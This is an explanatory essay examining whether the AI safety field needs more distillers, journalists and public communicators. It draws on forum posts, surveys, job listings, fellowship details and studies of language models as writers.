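# The argument that AI safety needs more writers, explainers and communicators

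## What the argument says, and the first call for explainers

AI safety is research, policy work and public work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2022, a number of people in the field have argued that it trains and hires too many researchers relative to people who explain the research, report on it or bring it to the public. They have argued this mostly on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong covers reasoning and AI, and has a companion site, the Alignment Forum, for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good, so posts there often give advice about which job to take.

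"Communicator" covers several jobs. A distiller explains other people's technical research clearly, mainly for readers in or near the field. A journalist reports on AI for a news outlet, answers to an editor and does not start from a conclusion. A public explainer writes articles and books, or makes videos, for people who may never have heard of the subject. A staff writer produces reports and announcements for a research institute or campaign group, which decides the message. The skills for these jobs, such as following a proof or getting a reluctant source to talk, overlap less than the common label suggests, so a lack of good distillers would be weak evidence that the field also lacks journalists.

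For any of these jobs, the advice to take it up instead of research rests on four premises:

1. The work is valuable.
2. Too few capable people do it.
3. One more person would add more there than in research. Economists call this the marginal value of the extra person.
4. Newcomers can do the work well enough not to cause harm, for instance by spreading errors or by making the field look foolish.

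Each premise can fail even if the ones before it hold, so showing that the work is valuable does not establish the rest. Clear explanations might be valuable and scarce, and a given person might still do more good in a laboratory. A shortage of writers is also different from a shortage of paid jobs for them. If plenty of able writers already want the work and nobody will employ them, a call for more writers would only add to the number of applicants.

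### Research debt

Chris Olah and Shan Carter had made much of this case five years earlier in *Research Debt* (2017), for machine learning and for science in general. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra maintenance that quickly written code needs later. Olah and Carter argued that research builds up a similar debt when scientists publish half-digested ideas with poor notation and mediocre explanations, because everyone who comes afterwards has to spend longer reading them. They called the work of clearing this debt "distillation".

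The argument for the value of good explanation is arithmetic. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another's work, each person spends *a* hours writing up their ideas, however large the group is, and *b* hours reading each colleague, for a total of about *a* + *bN* hours. If, to use invented numbers, writing takes ten hours and reading each colleague takes one, each person spends about 20 hours in a group of ten and about 110 in a group of a hundred. If everyone then spends twice as long on writing, and this halves the reading time, the total rises to 25 hours in the small group but falls to 70 in the large one. The value of a good explanation therefore depends on how many people need it, and for an obscure result with a few specialist readers, the extra writing may never save as much time as it takes.

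The readership can grow, however. Jonas Hallgren stresses in *The benefits of distillation in research* that better explanations leave newcomers with less to struggle through before they start research, so more people enter the field, and sooner.

Olah and Carter wrote that a field cannot hand the job of distilling research to "less skilled non-experts", because refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as finding it. They also wrote that almost no one was filling the role of distiller. In their experience, lots of people wanted to do the work but found no career path, few places to learn and little recognition that it counted as a research contribution.

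### Wentworth's call

Lizka (2022) recommended the essay to the EA Forum on 15 March in *Distillation and research debt*. About three weeks later, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers* (2022), which popularized the idea in AI safety. Wentworth wrote that many technical alignment researchers are bad to mediocre at writing up their results, and that even the better ones take a long time to do it.

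Wentworth's evidence was an example from his own work on the mathematics of abstraction, meaning the high-level summaries people use to think about complicated systems. He treated an abstraction as information that a system carries redundantly, and argued that this is equivalent to information that stays relevant at a distance. The post explaining the result appeared about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics. Even then, he did not think the explanation was very good, and he had still not managed to write a good account of why anyone should find the result interesting.

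Wentworth proposed two jobs. An independent distiller picks published work, explains its motivation, possible uses and core intuitive story without the formalism, and invents new examples. Wentworth named Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as an example, though Miles's audience was broader than he had in mind. An adjunct distiller works alongside one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see what they are doing. Wentworth thought it could also speed up the research itself, since good examples help the people who had the idea.

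Wentworth thought the scarce skills were mostly mathematical. A distiller must come up with examples unaided while reading an argument, and extract the story from it. Writing and drawing come after that. The distiller must also do most of the work of making the research understandable, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to. For the adjunct, Wentworth said the bottleneck was instead finding a researcher to work with, which is again a shortage of openings. He advised simply asking people.

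Of the four premises, the post best supports the one about value. Its evidence for scarcity is a practitioner's impression that there was "a lot of potential space", with no count of anything. The two-month delay is suggestive evidence for marginal value, because a researcher freed from two months of writing could do two months of research. The real saving would be smaller, because the researcher would have to spend time teaching the material to an adjunct, and some of the time spent on a write-up goes into understanding the result.

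Several of Wentworth's readers pressed that last point. One commenter on the Alignment Forum weakly disagreed that distilling is separate from research. The commenter argued that researchers constantly read something, get confused and then become less confused, but don't write down how. Someone preparing an explanation may also discover that the source is wrong, and that discovery is original research. The commenter had spent most of the previous five months on explanatory writing and suspected that no reader would learn as much from it as its writer had. A mathematician compared two fields. Arithmetic geometers expect authors to explain themselves fully, whereas thin explanations are standard in enumerative geometry. People in enumerative geometry sometimes move faster, but they leave gaps in the foundations and miss critical points hidden in the details.

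If these commenters are right, the field would do better to get its researchers to explain more, and its funders to reward them for it, than to recruit a new class of people. Another commenter answered that many who hope to become alignment researchers will never be good enough to be very effective, and that many of them might achieve more as distillers. That only works if distilling takes less ability than research, which Olah and Carter denied. It seems plausible that distilling takes less ability when the material is introductory, since the ideas are settled and the main task is patience with beginners, but this is hard to believe for new theory. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential analysis by Evan Hubinger and colleagues of how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own, shows how blurred the line between distillation and research is. One LessWrong commenter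 ranked it among the most valuable distillations in alignment because it set out ideas that many researchers already used, but it was also on the first distillation contest's list of texts that students might usefully distil.

### Contests, a course and a fellowship

That contest opened within weeks of Wentworth's post. EA UC Berkeley's *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) invited university students to explain a piece of alignment research more clearly, with a new example or application, for prizes of $250 to $2,500. The organiser hoped to reach computer science students who had never heard of alignment and to get those who had more deeply involved. Useful distillations were listed last among the aims, and only as a potential result. The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities, and five judges who worked in alignment awarded 17 prizes. Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won first prize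 for explaining one of Wentworth's own research programmes. To assess the contest afterwards, the organiser counted the new people it had attracted and, after consulting Wentworth, reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The contest seems to have worked as a search for research talent, but it would be odd to count that as a success for the view that the field needs fewer researchers and more explainers.

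Hallgren and Callum McDougall tried teaching instead. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) described a six-week trial course for groups of three or four people who already knew the basics of AI safety. They would spend two weeks forming a view of what makes a distillation useful, three weeks understanding a piece of research and distilling it, and a final week reviewing how it went. The organisers admitted that they were not sure what makes a distillation great, and Wentworth had persuaded them to rebuild an earlier version of the course from scratch. One applicant commented that distillation was "my Plan B if research engineering doesn't work out".

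In *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* (2022), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explanations that someone who had never read a technical paper or a LessWrong post could follow. Entries were to draw on several sources and cover more ground than a distillation of one paper. One reader estimated that an excellent piece might take over 100 hours, so entrants would be working for only a chance at less than $20 an hour. CAIS also urged people to be mindful of the risks of outreach, to know their audience and to contact CAIS before publicly using the arguments it had collected. CAIS was stating the argument's fourth premise as a worry.

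AISafety.info, a large online collection of questions and answers that Miles started, came closest to employing distillers. In early 2023 it offered up to five writers $2,500 a month, a rate of $30,000 a year, for three months of full-time work on its answers. It prepared a second round of at least five places for that July and used a three-day "write-a-thon" in June to help select the fellows. The organisers told volunteers for a similar event in October that they did not need a high level of technical knowledge (AISafety.info, 2023). They, too, advertised the writing partly as a way in for aspiring researchers.

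The most quoted judgement on all this activity is a LessWrong reader's later review of *Call For Distillers* itself. The reviewer wrote that some of the results had been great, but so many were "kinda meh" that the word "distillation" in a title now made them flinch. Writing an explanation is a natural way to learn a subject, so learners had written a great many, and most of them were not yet skilled. The reviewer did not blame Wentworth, who had called for distillers rather than the distillations that contests produced. One reader's impression is weak evidence about dozens of texts, but the design of the programmes supports it, since nearly all of them offered a few weeks of work and a step towards something else. Even Wentworth's model adjunct, Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of Hubinger and of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, seemed to Wentworth to be distilling on the way to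 doing research.

In May 2022 a critic on LessWrong argued that encouragement and prize money would yield mediocre explanations, because hardly anyone knows how to explain well and the skill is difficult to learn alone. Wentworth broadly agreed, and wrote that his post had not addressed the main bottleneck. But he thought funders could still find and pay the few good explainers, who should be unusually easy to spot because their work is public and even a non-specialist can tell whether it makes sense. The main risk he saw was that readers would wrongly believe they had understood, which they could test by using the idea. A commenter on the Berkeley contest had also worried about this, because a distillation may read well and contain subtle mistakes that only someone in the field would catch. The commenter's worry seems stronger than Wentworth's answer, at least for theory, where a beginner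 may have no way to use the idea.

### Can language models do the writing?

In the comments on *Call For Distillers*, one reader asked when large language models could start to distil, and another liked the idea of training GPT-3 on forum posts, mostly as entertainment. A few years later, when OpenAI's GPT-4o was current, Tyler John proposed on the EA Forum that a few people with good judgement should direct "swarms" of AI writers to produce material on AI safety, beginning with social media. John estimated that the best models wrote better than 99% of people, though not as well as the best human writers. He also put Anthropic's Claude at about the 90th percentile of technology journalists for facts, clarity and style, which is the more relevant comparison because most people are not candidates for a writing job. John saw a risk that influential readers would associate AI safety with spam.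 A commenter objected that the field was short of excellent material, and that producing more material would not fix this.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where models help. The researchers showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise three kinds of abstract for the same papers: the authors' original, a version of it edited by a model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Readers could not reliably tell which was which, but they rated the edited abstracts highest and the fully generated ones lowest. A model editing an abstract starts from the authors' choice of what matters, whereas a model working from the full paper has to make that choice itself, which is close to what Wentworth meant by extracting the core story. But the model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old, so we can infer little from its failures about what the best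 current systems can do.

The same caution applies to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo improve passages from language-technology papers. Twenty experts found the new versions more understandable and more exciting overall, though they also expressed negative attitudes toward models. If a model that old could already improve specialists' prose in the eyes of other specialists, the ability to polish prose is no longer scarce.

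Accuracy is harder to settle. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini simplified expert summaries and specialists then revised the results. Automatic scores generally favoured the model's versions, which stayed closer to the source, but the specialists' revisions could preserve technical terms and the strength of the original claims. The paper concludes that such output should serve as a draft. *Generics in science communication* (2026) examines sentences like "the treatment reduces pain", which report a finding without saying for whom or how often. Two leading models interpreted such sentences more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend, and so may overstate conclusions when they summarise. Human experts make a related mistake by overlooking how differently lay readers interpret the same sentences.

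The evidence about the strongest recent models is anecdotal and comes from people who use them to write software. In *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a LessWrong post of 2026, a user of coding agents complains that they explain themselves badly given how capable they are. They coin jargon such as "3-submission backtest budget", change their terms from one line to the next and write as though the reader had watched every step of the work. The user suggests that this happens because the models that grade answers in training are often given the whole record of the task, so an answer need not make sense by itself. A commenter had the same problem with Claude Fable and GPT 5.5, which corrected errors in a document by adding remarks about the old version that no new reader would understand. Another got much better results by first having the model look up guides to good writing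 in the relevant genre. These complaints do not show that current models distil badly, because explaining a published paper to a stranger is a different task from reporting on one's own coding session. They do describe models failing to cross the gap to the reader, and crossing it is one of the scarce skills Wentworth listed.

All this most weakens the third premise, which is about how much an additional person adds. In 2022, a newcomer who could turn a dense paper into readable prose offered a researcher something that was otherwise slow to get. Now the researcher can get a draft in minutes, and the newcomer adds only what the draft lacks. Someone who can tell when a fluent paragraph misstates a theorem may add even more than before, because there are more fluent paragraphs to check. The premise also compares explaining with research, and models have taken over tasks in both. Whether a person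 should now choose explaining over research depends partly on which job models are taking over faster.

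## Whether communicators are in short supply

The second premise is that too few capable people do this work. People in the field usually write about this as a "talent gap" or a "bottleneck", but they use these terms for three different situations.

AI safety communication may be neglected, meaning that few people do it relative to its importance. Showing this requires a count of the people doing it and an argument about what one more would achieve, since a handful of people may be enough for a small job.

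Employers may be unable to fill their posts for communicators. If so, vacancies would stay open for months, pay would rise, and an employer's second choice would be far worse than the first. Training more people would help in that case.

The shortage may instead be of paid jobs. Several competent people would then compete for each opening, and those not hired would write in their spare time or leave for other careers. The remedy would be more funding or an employer's decision to create a job.

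A field can have unfilled posts at one level of seniority and too few posts at another. For example, organizations may be unable to find a head of communications while beginners struggle to get a first contract.

### What leaders said they wanted

The usual evidence is a survey from the Meta Coordination Forum, a 2024 meeting of people who run or fund effective altruism's central organisations. Moss and Sleegers (2025) reported the results in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. Twenty-five attendees rated, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills across the movement over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8, and philosophical training the lowest, 3.0. Media and public engagement scored high, as did management and government and policy expertise, while many technical skills scored lower. Respondents disagreed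 considerably about most skills, and media was not among the few on which Moss and Sleegers saw closer agreement.

A leader might give a skill a high score because it is hard to find, or because it matters a great deal even though plenty of people have it, and the scores don't distinguish between these reasons. Moss and Sleegers came closer to measuring scarcity when they asked, in the same survey, how much money would make an organisation indifferent between hiring its first-choice and second-choice candidates. The average was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one, so respondents thought their best candidates were hard to replace, especially at senior level. But they were answering for a typical post at their own organisation, so their answers don't show whether a good writer is harder to replace than a good researcher.

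The survey also covered effective altruism as a whole. On average, respondents would have given AI about 27% of the movement's resources, with large shares for global health and farm animals, so someone who rated media skills highly may have been thinking of a campaign for another cause. The organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding, and had invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising, so it isn't surprising that the group valued media skills. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two later wrote that they had felt rushed. A shorter version sent to a wider set of organisations drew seven replies.

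A later poll, more closely related to AI safety, was held in February 2026, when the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to choose up to three areas of work that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the most popular choices. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike. The result is still decent evidence that many senior people consider public and political work neglected. It is weaker evidence that communicators are in short supply, because advocacy means winning support for a position, and someone who wants more of it may not want to fund reporters or distillers.

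### The argument from fellowships

In August 2025, a former fellow of Non-Trivial, a selective programme for pre-university students, argued on the EA Forum that the field's training produces the wrong people. Most newcomers enter the field through a fellowship, a selective, paid training programme lasting several months. The writer counted over 20 full-time fellowships but knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants.

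The writer thought this had effects well beyond the fellowships. People who get a place are more likely to stay in the field, and some later move into advocacy or management, so many people now doing that work first had to prove themselves at something else. Someone who narrowly missed a research fellowship might have been outstanding at advocacy, but would have had no obvious way in and might have concluded that research was the only way to contribute. The writer had spent about 30 hours on the question and talked to some two dozen people, and admitted that there was very little data.

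The account of how selection works is plausible, and it fits writing as well as it fits management. But if at least 50 people apply for each place, as the 2% acceptance rate implies, the field has no trouble attracting interest and is short of places instead. The rate would point to a shortage of talent only if nearly all the applicants were unsuitable, and it doesn't measure that. Research fellowships are hardly easier to get into, since by the writer's account they accept fewer than 5%.

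The writer cited the Meta Coordination Forum survey and described all seven of its top-rated skills as related to management or communication. A commenter with long experience of hiring objected that leadership and strategy, and government and policy expertise, are "emphatically not" either. Without those skills, the survey's support for communicators is one high rating for media skills, and much of the rest of its support is for other kinds of work.

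The same commenter discussed the post's example of two candidates for a senior management job. One had come through a research fellowship and become a research manager. The other had a business degree, had managed people at a technology company and had discovered AI safety in mid-career. The post's writer thought employers would prefer the researcher because a fellowship looks like proof of commitment. The commenter would also choose the researcher, but because researchers can learn to manage people adequately. The commenter had trained some to do so, but could not teach the manager enough of the technical side to set good priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, all of whom dropped out.

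How far this applies to communicators depends on the job. It applies to distillers, if Wentworth was right that their scarce skills are mostly mathematical. It applies much less to a reporter or a film-maker, who has to understand an expert's answer but not decide which experiments to run. The hiring commenter also described four good hires who had looked less committed than either candidate in the example. The commenter admitted that the organisation might well have passed over two or three of them if the person reading their applications had not recognised what made them stand out. This helps the writer's case, because employers who can recognise a strong research fellow may not know what to look for in a writer.

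Another reader suggested that organisations hesitate to take on beginners outside research because careless operations work can seriously damage an organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Public writing carries a similar risk, because mistakes go out under the organisation's name.

### Generalists, and a category that nobody counted

By April 2026 the argument had shifted to generalists, including programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff and founders. The organisers of the Generator Residency, a three-month training programme then about to start, argued on both forums that generalists were one of the field's largest talent gaps. They expected about 20 research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year, and counted roughly seven programmes for everyone else, with around 300 places. Only two of the seven train communicators.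 Tarbell is for journalists, and the Frame Fellowship is for people who make videos and other content. The others prepare people to found organisations, work in politics or run university groups.

There are seven or eight trainee researchers for each trainee preparing for another role. The organisers also estimated that a few thousand people now work in the field as researchers and a few hundred in other roles, so on those figures the field trains people in about the same proportions as it employs them. Anyone who thinks the balance of training is wrong therefore has to argue that the mix of jobs is wrong too, which requires separate evidence that the other roles are neglected.

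Their evidence from hiring is more useful. They reported that an advertisement for a research post tends to attract dozens of qualified applicants, while one for another kind of post may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. Their list of the hardest roles to fill includes professionals who can handle communications about policy and research. That description would cover a press officer or a staff writer at an institute, but not a newspaper reporter.

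This is the most direct evidence that employers struggle to find communicators, but it is thin. The organisers gave no separate figures for communications posts, named no employers and had a training programme to fill. The core requirements also explain much of the difficulty. Applicants needed a strong commitment to the mission and more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides, and an employer who insists on both before looking at anyone's writing will reject most professional writers. The organisers claimed only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and declined to say that they do more good.

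A month later, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed all the posts and documents on hiring and training that Zurek could find from about the previous three years. It has sections on technical research, policy and governance, operations and fieldbuilding (work that recruits, trains and connects people in the field), grantmaking, and leadership, but none on communication. Communication appears mainly as a skill that policy staff need for writing memos and explaining technical matters to officials.

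The field may have no shortage of communicators. Employers who struggle to hire do complain in public, and Zurek found at least three posts from mid-April 2026 alone about the difficulty of hiring operations staff or fieldbuilders. If communications jobs had gone unfilled on the same scale, someone would probably have written about that too.

However, the review's sources make it risky to echo conclusions of this kind. Zurek, who had been in AI safety for only four months, warned that much of the information came from a few people and organisations that publish a lot, above all MATS (formerly SERI MATS). MATS trains mostly technical researchers and had asked mostly about them. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and fewer of the interviews covered governance than technical work. The interviewees stressed the lack of senior researchers who could supervise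 beginners, but they also valued communication as part of a policy job.

Zurek also listed information that the field ought to publish, including hiring needs at policy organisations, whether incubators can find enough founders, and a reliable count of everyone who works on AI safety full-time. Even this list has no separate entry for communicators. The lack of reports about them therefore seems to reflect missing data more than a healthy supply, though it is slight evidence against the idea that many employers are looking for writers and failing to find them. It doesn't show whether organisations lack writing jobs they need, because an organisation that has never created such a job won't report trouble filling it.

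### Who hires writers, and on what terms

Job advertisements give a rough idea of how many posts exist. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, runs a job board for work it considers high-impact. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the board listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, and that roles calling for outreach or communication skills "trail the pack". 80,000 Hours expected there might be more of these roles in future, because many people working on AI risk think good communicators who understand AI could be highly valuable.

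A later tally covered 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the same board between March 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 253 (6.9%) were tagged for outreach skills, or about seven a month across all the organisations listed, while 43% were tagged for research skills. The outreach tag was more common among non-governmental organisations, appearing on 92 of 440 postings (21%). The board misses jobs that organisations fill privately, and the outreach tag probably covers more than writing, so the number of writing posts could be higher or lower. Still, respected people call the skill valuable and few employers advertise for it, and a lack of paid posts would explain both.

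The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which offered prizes for public explanations in 2022, has since moved from occasional payments towards salaries. In early 2025 it advertised for a network of contributing writers, both technical and general. The advertisement for news writers, CAIS's *Contributing Writer*, offered contract work at $30 to $50 an hour, depending on expertise and the project. Writers would work on the AI Safety Newsletter and a forthcoming platform for journalism about AI's effects on security, politics and the economy. CAIS wanted its technical writers to draft and edit parts of research papers, which is close to the job of Wentworth's adjunct distiller. The hourly rate is respectable, but CAIS was building a pool of writers to draw on project by project, which is hard to plan a career around. Remote Rocketship's *Remote Jobs at Center for AI Safety* also lists a full-time post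 from the same weeks, writing for the new platform at $60,000 to $80,000 a year.

The platform was probably AI Frontiers (2025), which opened on 7 April of that year by inviting scholars and practitioners to contribute. It was still publishing in September 2026, with CAIS funding. AI Frontiers relies on submissions from specialists, which a small team edits, so it created a few jobs for editors but not many for staff writers. Its head of publications is Adam Khoja, apparently the Berkeley student who won the 2022 distillation contest, so the winner may have become an editor as well as a researcher.

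In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made editing its newsletter a full-time job, based in San Francisco. Its listing, *Newsletter Editor*, gives a salary of $80,000 to $110,000. CAIS's website now lists the position as filled, but the same notice appears under its general invitation to express interest, so it is weak evidence that CAIS hired anyone. Lawfare's short biography *Jakub Kraus* is better evidence, because it describes Kraus as an associate editor at CAIS. He had already written a weekly AI policy newsletter and hosted a podcast at another organisation, and had then covered AI for Lawfare as a Tarbell fellow.

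In February 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) began to recruit a whole public engagement team. Its advertisement *Head of Video* (2026) offered $110,000 to $190,000 and called public awareness the "single biggest bottleneck" in AI safety. This is a claim about what the field most needs, and CAIS made it while recruiting to meet that need. CAIS did not say that suitable people were hard to find. Another CAIS post that year, *Communications Lead (Research Translation)*, comes about as close as any to a salaried distiller for the public. The person would turn technical work into explainers, briefs and answers to common questions, and check that the claims were accurate.

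These are good jobs, but few newcomers could get the senior ones. Hirebase's *Center for AI Safety* lists five to eight years of experience for the head of social media and more than ten for the head of public engagement. Someone starting out would have to look for smaller openings, such as CivAI's *Freelance writer*, a part-time role writing short articles to accompany the organisation's AI demonstrations. Salaried posts below the head-of-department level do come up. In mid-2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a full-time remote post for a senior communications associate at $60,000 to $80,000.

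CAIS may be unusual in wanting so many communicators. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety and gives grants to people who make content about it, wrote in 2026 that most AI safety organisations want people to engage with their work but have no communications specialists (*AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see*). They are wary of hiring creators who don't know the field, for fear that they will handle the material irresponsibly. Careful vetting and supervision could address this fear, but communications is a low priority for these organisations, so they don't spend the time and their work goes unexplained.

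This account reconciles evidence that otherwise looks contradictory. An organisation that says it has found no communicator it trusts and a capable film-maker who says nobody in the field will hire one can both be right. There are applicants and some demand, but neither side can easily tell whether the other is any good. BlueDot would rather teach AI safety to people who already write, film or edit very well than teach those crafts to people who already know AI safety. The hiring commenter took the opposite view of managers. The two positions are compatible, because a film-maker can ask an expert to check a script, while a manager has to make technical judgements every week.

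BlueDot also wrote that there is "no clear way to make a living" from AI safety content. Several of its proposals would address both money and trust. For example, a specialist studio could take paid work from many organisations, so that each wouldn't need to vet its own film-maker, and could spend the profits on content it chose itself. A larger fund could support an excellent creator for years instead of months. These views come from one grantmaker's dealings with creators, and BlueDot presents the proposals as starting points. It had given creators over $200,000 in six months and hoped to triple that by the end of the year. At the salary that CAIS offered its newsletter editor, $200,000 every six months would employ about four people.

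## The case for more journalists on AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, trains reporters who want to cover AI and pays their salaries while they work in newsrooms. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, posted on the EA Forum in early 2025, argues for the career. Its author, who posts as Michel, was a new Tarbell employee writing in a personal capacity.

### Four routes to influence

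Michel describes four ways reporting can change how people develop and govern AI, and gives a published article as an example of each.

Reporters can scrutinise draft rules. Euractiv, a news site covering European politics, followed the negotiations over the EU's AI Act in detail. Michel credits its coverage with helping policymakers see why the law should not exclude general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and thinks this may have shaped the final text. Michel acknowledges in a footnote that the evidence for this is anecdotal.

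Reporters can also expose harm. 404 Media, a technology news site, found that an AI platform funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was generating images that might count as child pornography. A cloud computing provider then dropped the platform.

An explainer can put a subject on the political agenda. Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay on the "race to god-like AI" reportedly helped create the political will for the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute.

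The fourth route is investigation. Vox's Future Perfect section revealed the restrictive non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI used with departing staff, and OpenAI promptly changed them.

The examples from 404 Media and Vox are the most convincing, because in each a company changed a specific practice soon after a reporter exposed it. The two about governments are weaker. Many people were trying to influence the AI Act, so it is hard to say what one outlet's coverage added. Hogarth was a technology investor, not a reporter, and wrote the essay to argue for slowing the race down. Michel warns that journalism "leads with questions rather than answers" and may not suit someone who wants to promote a particular solution. By that standard the essay was advocacy, although a newspaper published it, so it is weak evidence of what an additional reporter would achieve.

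Michel also chose all four examples because they seemed to have worked. For its career review *Journalism*, 80,000 Hours looked for systematic studies of what reporting achieves and struggled to find any. The effects of the review's own examples are uncertain too. In March 2020 Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* for wearing masks, and an American health official later called her criticism of the official advice the "tipping point" for the government's change of position. But the government might have changed its advice a few weeks later anyway.

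The review also describes a failure, a 2002 story in the same newspaper reporting that Iraq was seeking parts for an atomic bomb. The story relied heavily on anonymous officials and its claims proved dubious, but it featured prominently in the rhetoric for war. Any estimate of the value of AI journalism would have to subtract the harm done by stories like that. The review notes that even accurate AI coverage could do harm, because stories about impressive systems might encourage an arms race.

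### How many reporters there are

Michel's evidence that reporters are scarce is an estimate by Shakeel Hashim, a colleague at Tarbell. Hashim estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, excluding Tarbell's fellows. The post does not explain how Hashim counted, and the numbers depend on the definition of full-time coverage. For example, a business reporter who writes mostly about OpenAI and chip makers might belong in either group.

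The estimate is probably too low now. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell's 2025 class alone had 16 fellows, close to Hashim's full-time total. In November 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that there was "a lot more tech reporting and more every day", and wasn't sure the area needed more investment. His comments are among the reviews in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants.

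Even an accurate count would show only that few people do the work. Michel's remarks about newsrooms are better evidence of whether editors struggle to find reporters. Although journalism is losing jobs, AI is one of the few subjects that newsrooms want to cover more. But reporters without expertise find AI difficult to cover, and the job leaves them little time to learn. Outlets that depend on clicks also have little reason to pay for long investigations. Editors who want a reporter who understands AI may therefore be unable to find or pay one.

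### What one more reporter is worth

Michel's boldest claim is that grantmakers value an additional AI journalist more than an additional researcher in AI policy or technical alignment. It probably comes from *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value different things relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. Alexander received 61 replies and kept 50, mostly excluding people who failed a question testing whether they understood the task. A commenter calculated that the median answers made a typical AI journalist worth 1.2 typical technical researchers, or 1.7 typical policy people.

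This is the ranking Michel reports, but the survey supports it only weakly. Not all the respondents were grantmakers. Michel's claim is about the marginal person, but Alexander asked about a researcher "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate rather than the last one admitted. Alexander recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point. Many respondents said they were very unsure, so 1.2 is hard to tell apart from 1. The lead over policy staff is larger, but another commenter objected that one of the survey's two policy categories described someone far less qualified than the technical researcher.

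The survey also leaves out the cost of training each person. A commenter familiar with MATS's finances implied that an additional place cost about $20,000 to $25,000, while Tarbell's stipend in 2025 was $50,000, before any spending on training. Even if a journalist is worth 1.2 researchers, money spent on MATS places would have bought nearly twice as much of what the respondents valued. This comparison overstates MATS's advantage, because other people had often paid for its students' earlier training. The difference in cost also matters more to a funder than to someone choosing between the two careers.

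One reader wondered whether journalists scored well because there were so few of them. If so, their advantage should shrink as Tarbell trains more. Alexander's survey, like the Meta Coordination Forum survey, records the beliefs of people in and around the field, few of whom had probably run a newsroom.

### Journalism as a career

80,000 Hours is more cautious than Michel. It rates journalism "sometimes recommended", meaning it may be the best option for people who are an especially good fit. The most influential jobs are highly competitive. In 2021 the median American journalist earned $48,370. Official forecasters expected the number of jobs to fall 9% by 2031, but still expected about 4,900 openings a year.

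New reporters also have less freedom than Michel's examples suggest. An editor may assign their stories, and someone else often writes the headline, which is all that many people read. It can take several years to earn discretion over what to cover. Much of the work repeats what other outlets have published, or tries to be first with news that readers would have heard a day later anyway. Kelsey Piper of Vox told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that her median story might get 15,000 to 20,000 readers, though a small audience can be enough if it includes the right person.

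The two assessments mostly cover different things. Michel writes about one growing subject in a shrinking industry, while 80,000 Hours writes about the industry as a whole, using pay figures from before the boom in AI coverage. They disagree more directly about who should apply. Michel wants people who would otherwise go into AI governance or technical research to consider reporting. 80,000 Hours thinks that people with technical skills relevant to a pressing problem probably have better options outside journalism, and that a good science reporter doesn't need such skills.

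### The Tarbell fellowship

According to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship*, fellows spend three months in full-time remote training in AI and journalism, with graded assignments and a week together at the end. They then work as newsroom reporters for nine months, sometimes followed by another year. Past hosts include *Time*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review*.

Pay for the Tarbell Fellowship has risen quickly. The 2025 round offered $50,000. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025) listed $60,000 to $80,000, and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows. For 2027–28, the range is $75,000 to $120,000, and $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows. Low pay is no longer much of an objection to the fellowship, but it may be one to the career that follows, because fellows whose hosts don't keep them on have to look for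 work at ordinary newsroom rates.

Tarbell has no shortage of applicants. Its first round, in 2023, drew more than 950 applications for seven places. Two years later, it was advertising for staff to vet more than 2,000 applications (Sawyer Bernath, *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, 2025). That would be at least 125 applications per place for a class the size of 2025's.

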